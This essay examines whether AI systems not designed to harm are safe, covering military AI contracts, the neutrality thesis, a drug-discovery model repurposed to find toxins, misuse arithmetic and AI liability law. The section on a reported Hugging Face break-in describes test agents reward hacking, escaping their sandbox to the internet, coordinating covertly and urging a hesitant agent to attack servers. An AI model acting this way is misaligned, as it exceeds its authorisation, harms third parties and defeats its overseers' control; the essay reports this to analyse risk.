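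Anthropic and the Pentagon then fell out over the terms. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted on ruling out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows it to keep the company's products out of defence contracts. A senior official said that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models. Users of Maven, a military system that helps analyse intelligence and identify targets, had switched to OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

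Other companies accepted broader terms. In May eight of them, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, agreed to supply AI to classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). That week hundreds of Google employees had urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that secrecy could keep them from finding out about harmful uses.

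OpenAI says it kept its own limits. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), the company writes that it is confident the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. One reason is that the models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can check how the Pentagon uses them. But the contract also allows the models to be used for "all lawful purposes". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that legal experts question how much OpenAI's limits mean without explicit exceptions in the contract. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the deal "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo.

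In August a federal judge ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation of the company as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had challenged the second ruling.

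The two companies are closer in position than their dispute can make them look. Neither promised that its models would never help to kill anyone. Both objected to weapons that act without human control, but that objection does not rule out a model that helps a human commander choose targets. The Future of Life Institute reports that AI-assisted targeting featured prominently in the American campaign against Iran. When journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use had not crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

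### Is a weapon "meant to harm" if it protects people?

Supporters of military AI see it as a way to protect people. OpenAI says it wants those defending the United States to have "the best tools". In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth compares Anthropic's limits to Boeing supplying planes and then telling the military whom it may shoot at.

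Many people may expect military AI both to save lives and to endanger them. Hadlington and colleagues gave 1,590 people 29 statements about AI in defence, some hopeful (that it could save lives) and some fearful (that it could start a new arms race). They used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, and kept 15 statements that fell into two groups, one about good outcomes and one about bad ones. One group would probably have been enough if people simply ranged from supporters to opponents.

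Some AI is meant to harm particular people, and its users think they are justified. The supporters are right that a country unable to defend itself might suffer far more deaths, but their argument concerns a weapon's ultimate aim. A targeting system is meant to help injure or kill the person it identifies, even if its owner hopes to save others by doing so. Surgery is different because the person being cut is the one it is supposed to help. If a protective ultimate aim made an application harmless, Mali's intelligence service could also call Lakana 360 harmless, and hardly any weapon in history would count as meant to harm.

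### Why general-purpose models do not fit the claim

The developers of a spam filter choose its one job before they start building it. They collect emails that people have marked as spam or genuine, and train the filter to tell the two apart.

The model behind a chatbot begins with a much broader task. As Chatterji and colleagues explain, developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Given some words, the model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next word. A standard way of scoring each prediction is

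loss = −log *p*(actual next word | preceding words),

and training adjusts the model to make the average loss smaller. Suppose a text reads "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that word is about 0.1, using natural logarithms. If it gave only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

A model is scored in the same way on a cookery book and a chemistry textbook. As it gets better at predicting both, it learns some cookery and some chemistry, although nobody listed the abilities it should end up with. Developers then train it further to give good answers and to refuse some harmful requests. Their intentions influence the model more directly at this stage, but it already has a wide range of abilities.

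Even the developers do not know all of those abilities in advance, so Anthropic tests its models for "emergent capabilities", which are abilities that appear without anyone specifically aiming for them.

Users keep finding new uses for AI applications after they are released. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who joined ChatGPT at different times all came to use it more. They attribute this partly to better models and partly to users slowly discovering new uses for abilities the models already had.

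Many of these abilities are also dual-use. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working code to exploit them, for under $50 a run in the cheapest cases. The same results could help a software company repair its product or help a thief break into it.

A general-purpose model is therefore "meant" to do only something vague, such as "to be useful". Whoever is using it decides the more specific purpose. For example, Claude models have helped people cook dinner and helped a consultant build Lakana 360, and Anthropic did not choose either task.

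### The version of the claim that survives

Most AI applications, and most uses of them, are not meant to harm people. The evidence is strongest for consumer chatbots, because researchers have classified more than a million conversations and found mostly ordinary requests. It is weaker for AI applications as a whole, because the usage studies count messages rather than products. OpenAI's studies also cover only accounts that individuals generally manage for themselves, so they provide little evidence about how armies and intelligence services use AI.

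## Does a maker's good intention make a technology safe?

Good intentions make a technology somewhat safer, because people who mean well build fewer harmful products and take more precautions. But good intentions cannot stop someone else from using the product to do harm, as a drug-discovery company demonstrated in an experiment it published in 2022. They also do not guarantee that the product will behave as its maker wants, a problem OpenAI ran into in July 2026.

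### The argument from intention

People who take comfort from the fact that AI applications are not meant to hurt anyone seem to reason roughly like this:

1. AI is a tool.
2. Tools have no aims of their own.
3. The people who make AI mean well.
4. Therefore AI poses little danger, or the only danger comes from bad users.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defended the first two premises in an essay that his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote that AI is a computer program that people own and control, like any other technology. He argued that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival but nothing similar has shaped AI, so it is a category error to imagine AI deciding to kill humanity. In his view, AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He also pointed out that people have panicked about many new technologies, including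 electric lighting and the internet, and asked those who predict disaster what evidence would prove them wrong.

Andreessen does not rely on the third premise, that the makers mean well, but others could defend it without assuming that AI companies are especially kind. A company that hurts its customers loses sales and gets sued, so even a selfish one has reasons to make its product safe.

Yet the premises do not support the conclusion that AI poses little danger unless bad users are too few or too weak to do much damage, and Andreessen does not try to show that they are. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) reproduces a later passage of the essay in which he agrees that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. People have used fire to cook and to burn each other, and he expects criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to use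 AI too. Someone who sees AI as a neutral tool therefore has a reason to worry about misuse, as many Americans already do.

Andreessen opposes using this danger as a reason to ban AI. *Why AI may not save the world*, a reply to his essay, quotes his point that most of the bad things people might do with AI, such as hacking the Pentagon, are already crimes. This is a reasonable answer to fraud, where the police can catch the culprit and a court can order repayment, but a weaker one to an attack that kills a great many people, particularly if the attacker expects to die in it.

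A technology can cause harm that nobody wants, as when a bridge collapses or a medicine has side effects. So we can't conclude that the only danger comes from bad users.

### Can a technology carry values?

Philosophers have argued for decades about a related claim, the neutrality thesis, which holds that only people's uses of technology are morally good or bad, not the technology itself. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's comparison with a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull. The mathematician Hannah Fry's example is GPS, which was designed for launching nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas. GPS also weakens the argument that good intentions make a technology safe, because a technology designed for peaceful purposes can presumably be put to warlike use in the same way.

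The philosopher Joseph Pitt made the most explicit case for neutrality in 2014, in an article whose title begins "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". According to Heyndels, Pitt argues that if a technology had moral values in it, people could identify them by examining it, and that because nobody can, no technology has them. Pitt says that when he looks at a road or a bridge he sees bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. For him, a value is somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act, and a bridge does not endorse anything.

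Langdon Winner had given a famous example for the opposite view in 1980, which *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) summarises. Robert Moses, who planned much of twentieth-century New York, built bridges so low that they obstructed public transport from poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods to more affluent public spaces. If Moses did this on purpose, his prejudice continued to affect people's journeys whatever later drivers thought about race. Historians dispute whether it was deliberate. Heyndels replies that the example doesn't need to be true, because Pitt claims that a technology *cannot* contain values, and a single possible case is enough to refute that.

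Heyndels also thinks Pitt examines technologies too narrowly. A full description of a car includes what the car is for, since otherwise nobody could say it had broken down. Historians and social scientists can discover what a thing is for by studying its design records and how people use it. If they find that a city put spikes on a bench to stop homeless people sleeping there, they have learned something about the values that shaped the bench.

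Kroes and van de Poel (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, propose two conditions for a technology to have a value built into it. Its designers must have meant it to serve that value, and using it must tend to serve that value because of the design. A Dutch sea dike meets both conditions, so it has safety built into it. A bread knife does not have killing built into it, even though a murderer could use one, because nobody designed it for killing.

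This account gives some support to people who stress the makers' aims. If a company builds a chatbot to help people and a poisoner uses it, killing is not built into the chatbot, just as it is not built into the bread knife. But the poisoner's victims still die. Kroes and van de Poel's conditions help decide how to describe a product morally, but they don't show how much damage someone can do with it.

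More recent accounts give less weight to the designer's aims. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, argues that technologies carry values by making certain actions more likely in given circumstances. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, point out that hardly anyone besides Pitt takes talk of values "in" a technology literally. In their version, a design carries a value if the design itself gives good reason to expect that using it will have effects in line with that value.

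One can write the basic comparison as

P(*outcome* | people have this design) > P(*outcome* | people do not have it),

where P stands for probability. The maker's intention does not appear in it. Suppose two equally well-meaning companies each release a chatbot, one that answers every question about poisons and one that declines the dangerous ones. The intentions are the same, but the first chatbot probably makes poisonings likelier. A purely neutral view has trouble explaining why anyone should care which of the two a company releases.

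Gabriel and Ghazavi conclude that any technology used on a large scale changes the balance of possible outcomes, and in that sense is not neutral. That seems right, but rejecting neutrality does not show that AI is dangerous or that its misuse could destroy anything. Nearly everything likely to result from an ordinary chatbot is harmless or useful, so by Swoboda and Lauwaert's test it mainly carries the value of helping people. It might still raise the chance of a catastrophe from, say, one in 100,000 a year to two in 100,000. A catastrophe would remain unlikely, but doubling the risk would matter a great deal.

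AI also differs from bridges and hammers in a way that affects the second premise, that tools have no aims. Pitt connects values with making decisions, and Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that some AI systems do make decisions. These systems, called agents, choose among possible actions to reach a goal. One way to build an agent is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a number rating the result, and gradually comes to favour actions that bring higher numbers.

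A trading agent might be set to maximise profit. Swoboda and Lauwaert note that such an agent could learn to place large orders and then cancel them, which misleads other traders about supply and demand and moves the price. The agent's owner may have wanted only honest profit, and the agent can mislead traders without being alive or disliking anyone.

Makers can also put this ability to choose to good use. Swoboda and Lauwaert describe experiments with text-based games in which agents with a built-in representation of moral values behaved more ethically than agents without one. So a maker's good aims can become part of how a system chooses, at least in a game. It is less clear how reliably this works in more complicated settings.

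### The drug-discovery experiment

The best-known demonstration that an AI system meant to help people can be used to harm them came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for new medicines. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to give a talk on how somebody might misuse such technology. Its researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and they later wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck" them, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

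The company's software proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally it gives lower scores to molecules that are likely to be toxic, because a medicine should not poison the patient. For the talk, the researchers made it favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which it predicted would be more toxic than an existing nerve agent.

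The work unsettled the researchers because it felt so ordinary. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons, Researchers Warn* that it was no different from what they had done before in the search for new drugs. Software that can recognise toxic molecules well enough to avoid them can also help someone find them. The company could not have left this ability out, because the software needed it to propose safe medicines.

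The researchers did not use the software to narrow down the list, and did not make or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University who was not involved, thought they were exactly right to stop there, since they had already shown what they needed to. The researchers published their account as *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) and briefed the White House's science office.

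The experiment is strong evidence about intentions but much weaker evidence about weapons, because the toxicity figures were the software's predictions and some could be wrong. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would also take much more work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. Elana Fertig, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up an attacker's work. The two views are compatible, because a tool can shorten one stage of a project while the later stages remain hard.

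The original software meets Kroes and van de Poel's conditions for having the value of health built into it, and the experiment does not change that. The company's good intentions affected what the software was for and what the researchers did after seeing the results, but they did very little to limit what someone else could find with it.

### A hundred people in a billion

Urbina and colleagues warned that it takes only "one bad apple" to cause actual harm. Even encouraging statistics about ordinary users are therefore not enough to show that a widely used technology is safe.

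Suppose an AI system has a billion users, and one in ten million is both malicious enough to attempt a terrible attack and able to carry it out with the system's help. The expected number of such people is

1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100.

In this example, 99.99999% of users are harmless. A company could truthfully advertise that figure, and 100 dangerous people would still be using its product.

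Even if the share is far smaller, there may well be someone. If *N* people use the system and each independently has a probability *p* of being malicious and able, the chance that there is at least one such person is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

which is very close to 1 − e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small.

| Share of users who are malicious and able | Expected number among a billion users | Chance of at least one |
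|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 10% |

These shares are made up, because nobody has measured the real one. It must be far higher than one in ten million for fraud. For an attack that could end civilisation, it might be zero, which would mean no attackers even among a billion people. And 100 capable people would not mean 100 attacks, because each person would have to make an attempt and get past a series of obstacles, with some probability of failing at each.

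The number of dangerous people can also grow without the intentions of the company or its users getting worse. Suppose that out of a billion users, one in 10,000 is malicious enough, which makes 100,000 people, and one in 1,000 of those is able to do great damage. That again gives 100. If a better model made one in 100 of them able, the number would rise to 1,000. Malice and ability may not be independent, though. People with the skills to do great damage usually have careers and families to lose, so fewer of them may be malicious. If so, a model that gives those skills to people without them could create more dangerous people than this calculation suggests.

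Hagendorff (2019) writes in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that researchers commonly have good intentions, while many of those who misuse their work do not. He thinks anyone releasing a powerful application should assume that some people with clearly malign motives, in governments, companies or private life, will try to exploit whatever is technically possible. He also expected easy-to-use tools to reduce the skill needed to do harm, and so increase the number of people who could do it. He does not prove that malicious people will always exist, but the history of crime makes this a safe assumption.

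The danger posed by the worst users depends on how much damage each one can do. A murderer with a kitchen knife can usually kill only a few people before someone stops him. A country can therefore accept a small share of violent knife owners, but it couldn't accept the same share if every knife could destroy a city. Chomsky's hammer analogy is reassuring partly because one person with a hammer can't do much damage.

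The average use is therefore a poor guide to the worst one, which weakens a later argument from Andreessen's firm. In December 2024, a16z's *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* argued that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. These are good reasons to use AI in cars and hospitals, but they are weak evidence about misuse by terrorists, which accident rates and diagnostic scores don't measure.

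The absence of a catastrophe so far is better evidence, but it covers only the roughly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 20% every year, the chance of getting through four years without one would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The record is strong evidence against the idea that misuse makes catastrophe almost certain each year, but we can't use it to distinguish a yearly risk of 5% from one of 0.005%. AI systems have also become much more capable during those years.

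### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the drug-discovery experiment, people changed what the software searched for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company though nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI (2026) explains that it ran the test without some of the safeguards that restrain its public products, so that it could find the limits of the models' ability. The company runs such tests partly to decide what safeguards its products need, so it had a protective reason for making the models less restrained.

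The agents were supposed to work separately, each on its own task, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal system OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and also found a way onto the internet.

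OpenAI asked two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of AI, to investigate what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Here too, the typical agent's behaviour would have been a poor guide to the worst outcome.

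The agents were trying to pass the test. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they assumed the automated grader would check how they had got those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents went into Hugging Face's systems mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

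OpenAI calls this behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. The company found that complex cheating became more common while it was training the model mainly responsible, and that the training then reinforced the cheating.

Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues found that agents understood the activity was unethical and joined because they expected it to help the group cheat.

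The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's security team, working with its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own test. One OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

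The outside investigation was useful but limited. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. They could read more than a thousand complete transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7–13 July. That period leaves out the earlier warning signs and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own research computers, for which the main source is OpenAI.

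Andreessen describes AI as something people control, but OpenAI did not control its agents that week. He was right that a program does not need to be alive and that nothing in this case resembled hatred of humans. But he inferred from this that AI has no goals, and these agents worked towards a passing score for days, breaking through another company's defences along the way. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that philosophers dispute whether AI systems really have goals, but the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers would have been the same whichever side is right.

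However, OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, but only within the test, and had weakened the training and filters that might have held them back. The incident doesn't show that an assistant will start hacking when given an ordinary task, such as booking a restaurant. It was also a loss of control rather than misuse.

An attack that nobody intended still matters for misuse, because someone else could want one like it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an OpenAI representative expects attackers to soon deploy groups of agents deliberately to do what OpenAI's agents did unprompted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, so a criminal who released a similar group might not be able to stop it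 either.

### What good intentions achieve

Malicious people would have behaved differently in both cases. A poisoner would have kept the list of molecules and chosen the most promising. Urbina and his colleagues stopped, warned others in their field and proposed limits on who can use such software. After the break-in, OpenAI slowed some of its research to improve security, watched its agents more closely and let outsiders examine what had gone wrong.

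If precautions of this kind stopped 99 of the 100 dangerous users in the billion-user example, that would be a large improvement, but it may not be enough, because one would remain. Good intentions also keep many harmful products from existing, since most AI developers would refuse to build a poison-finder for sale. It is a separate, technical question whether anyone can design a general-purpose model that is hard to misuse, but a company that does not care about misuse is unlikely to succeed.

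Meaning well does not always lead people to take precautions, though. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, run between April and June 2022, of people who work on language technology. The paper states that very few research projects have malicious motives. Of those who completed the survey, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. The most common answer, given by 31.8%, was that they did nothing to prevent misuse. Another 22.7% tried to choose research tasks they thought nobody would want to misuse.

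Only 48 of the 256 people who began the survey completed it, and nearly all were in Europe or North America. Those who finished 23 questions about misuse were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so an even larger share of the whole field may have been taking no precautions. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and habits may have changed since.

In an essay for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher observes that the neutrality thesis comforts inventors because it seems to free them of responsibility for what others do with their inventions. Heyndels argues that inventors can be responsible even for effects they did not foresee. He mentions a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. Presumably nobody at the company wanted that, but the company could have tested the camera on more people before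 selling it. Heyndels thinks makers can be blamed for their ignorance, especially when a product is new and many people will use it.

Before 2020, the researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had never thought about misuse of their software. The conference invitation made them consider it, and since they published their results, other drug developers have had much less excuse for overlooking the risk.

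Even the most careful maker controls only its own products. Andreessen argues against banning AI by saying that it is only "math and code", the easiest material in the world to come by. If he is right, people who do not mean well can build AI systems too, and the good intentions of today's leading companies will not affect what those systems are for.

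## How does the law treat harm that the maker did not intend?

Makers rarely escape legal responsibility just because they meant no harm. Regulators and courts mostly consider what harm the maker could have foreseen, which can include harm it did not intend. The law is less settled when the immediate cause is a crime by a third party. The US Congress has shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over such crimes, but it has passed no similar law for AI companies.

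In 1964 a head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into the head of its driver, Erling Larsen. General Motors argued that it had no duty to design cars to protect people in a crash, because crashing is not a car's intended purpose. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1968. It reasoned that collisions are a predictable part of driving, so a car maker must take reasonable care to limit the resulting injuries.

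### Purpose and misuse in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name.

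Misuse in this sense can be well-intentioned. Hospital staff might take software bought for sorting appointment letters and use it to decide which patients are urgent, and the provider could have foreseen that busy people would try this. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk will have to assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into products that it already regulates.

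The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by what they were for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put strict rules on others, such as screening job applicants, and put almost no rules on spam filters. This doesn't work for a general-purpose model, which can write a birthday poem and then rank job applicants. It would be classed as harmless based on its stated purpose, even though some of its possible uses are among the most dangerous.

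Sorting by purpose also gives companies a reason to describe their products narrowly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their obligations. In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant to filter job applications. An employer who does so anyway has changed the system's purpose and takes on the legal duties of a high-risk provider, perhaps without realising it.

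Lawmakers therefore added separate rules for general-purpose models that apply whatever a model's purpose. All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes from the models' most powerful capabilities and can spread widely. Systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this most advanced group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Help Net Security lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers of these models must address.

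The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers well. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

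### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, Europe's main AI law, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore exempts much of the AI that is meant to harm people, such as software for choosing targets. If both civilians and soldiers use a chatbot, the Act still covers its civilian use.

The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The attack on Hugging Face has made the testing exemption contentious, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (in Italian).

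The official's reading is sensible policy, since an agent's attack harms the people whose servers it hits whether or not the agent was on sale. But it is legally less secure, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. The companies may soon have reason to test the reading in court. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment.

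### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California and New York have written the word "catastrophic" into law. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

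- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the state replaced much of the original law three months after the governor signed it.

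| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Killed or seriously injured | Damage | Maximum penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Replaced in March 2026 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $1 million, then $3 million |

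The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version, like SB 53, has no such ban. Both laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents. Developers are penalised for breaking those duties, so a company could comply and still release a model that helps someone kill thousands. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires yearly independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

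The definition also counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it seems to exclude an attack that a skilled criminal directs closely with a model's help. Both states exclude information that people can easily find elsewhere, and lawful activity by the federal government, which would include most military use.

Congress could still override these laws. A draft federal bill in June 2026 used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). One of its successors, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the state laws on advanced models with federal rules. As of September, the act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

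The legal thresholds are tiny compared with the end of civilisation. Fifty-one people are about one in 160 million people alive today, and the world economy produces $1 billion in about five minutes. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and a strong hurricane often does more than $1 billion in damage. Chin's example of a catastrophe, a disaster with several million deaths, would be tens of thousands of times larger than the legal minimum.

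The low threshold is reasonable for a safety law. Precautions against an attack on 51 people will probably also make an attack on a million harder, and regulators can learn from smaller incidents before a larger one happens. But the phrase "catastrophic risk" in these laws does not mean that legislators have concluded AI could destroy civilisation.

### Negligence and defective design

Most claims over unintended harm rely on older law. In a negligence case, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution when

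*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss.

Suppose a filter costs an AI company $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 100,000. US agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the loss would be at least $10 trillion, and the filter would prevent an expected loss of at least $100 million a year. The company would be careless not to install it, even though the attack would almost certainly never happen. Nobody knows the probability this precisely, though, and each side's lawyers would argue for very different numbers.

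Design-defect law concerns the product more than the maker's conduct. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. Someone injured by a chatbot's answer might argue that a safer design was possible because a rival chatbot refuses the same request.

American courts have often refused to treat information as a product, though. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. A chatbot resembles both a machine and a book, and judges are still working out which rules apply. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI on ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability. The Next Web's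 *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes the product claims as the most consequential part of the suit.

A 2024 EU directive counts software as a product. Under the directive, a maker cannot escape liability for a defect merely because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

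In American negligence cases, a deliberate crime by someone else can relieve a defendant of liability, but it doesn't always. In 1970 a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, because crime in the building had been rising and the landlord had cut back on security. A defendant's knowledge of the danger can therefore decide the case. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI knew a particular user was dangerous. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing the company for allegedly failing to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting.

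### The gun makers' shield

Congress took the opposite approach to guns. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most civil lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. Victims can still sue over a defective design if, for example, a gun explodes in normal use. But if someone deliberately fires the gun in a crime, the law treats that person's act as the only legal cause of the injury, even if the maker could easily have foreseen the crime.

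Another exception allows lawsuits against companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns. Mexico relied on this exception when it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in 2021. It argued that the companies had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels.

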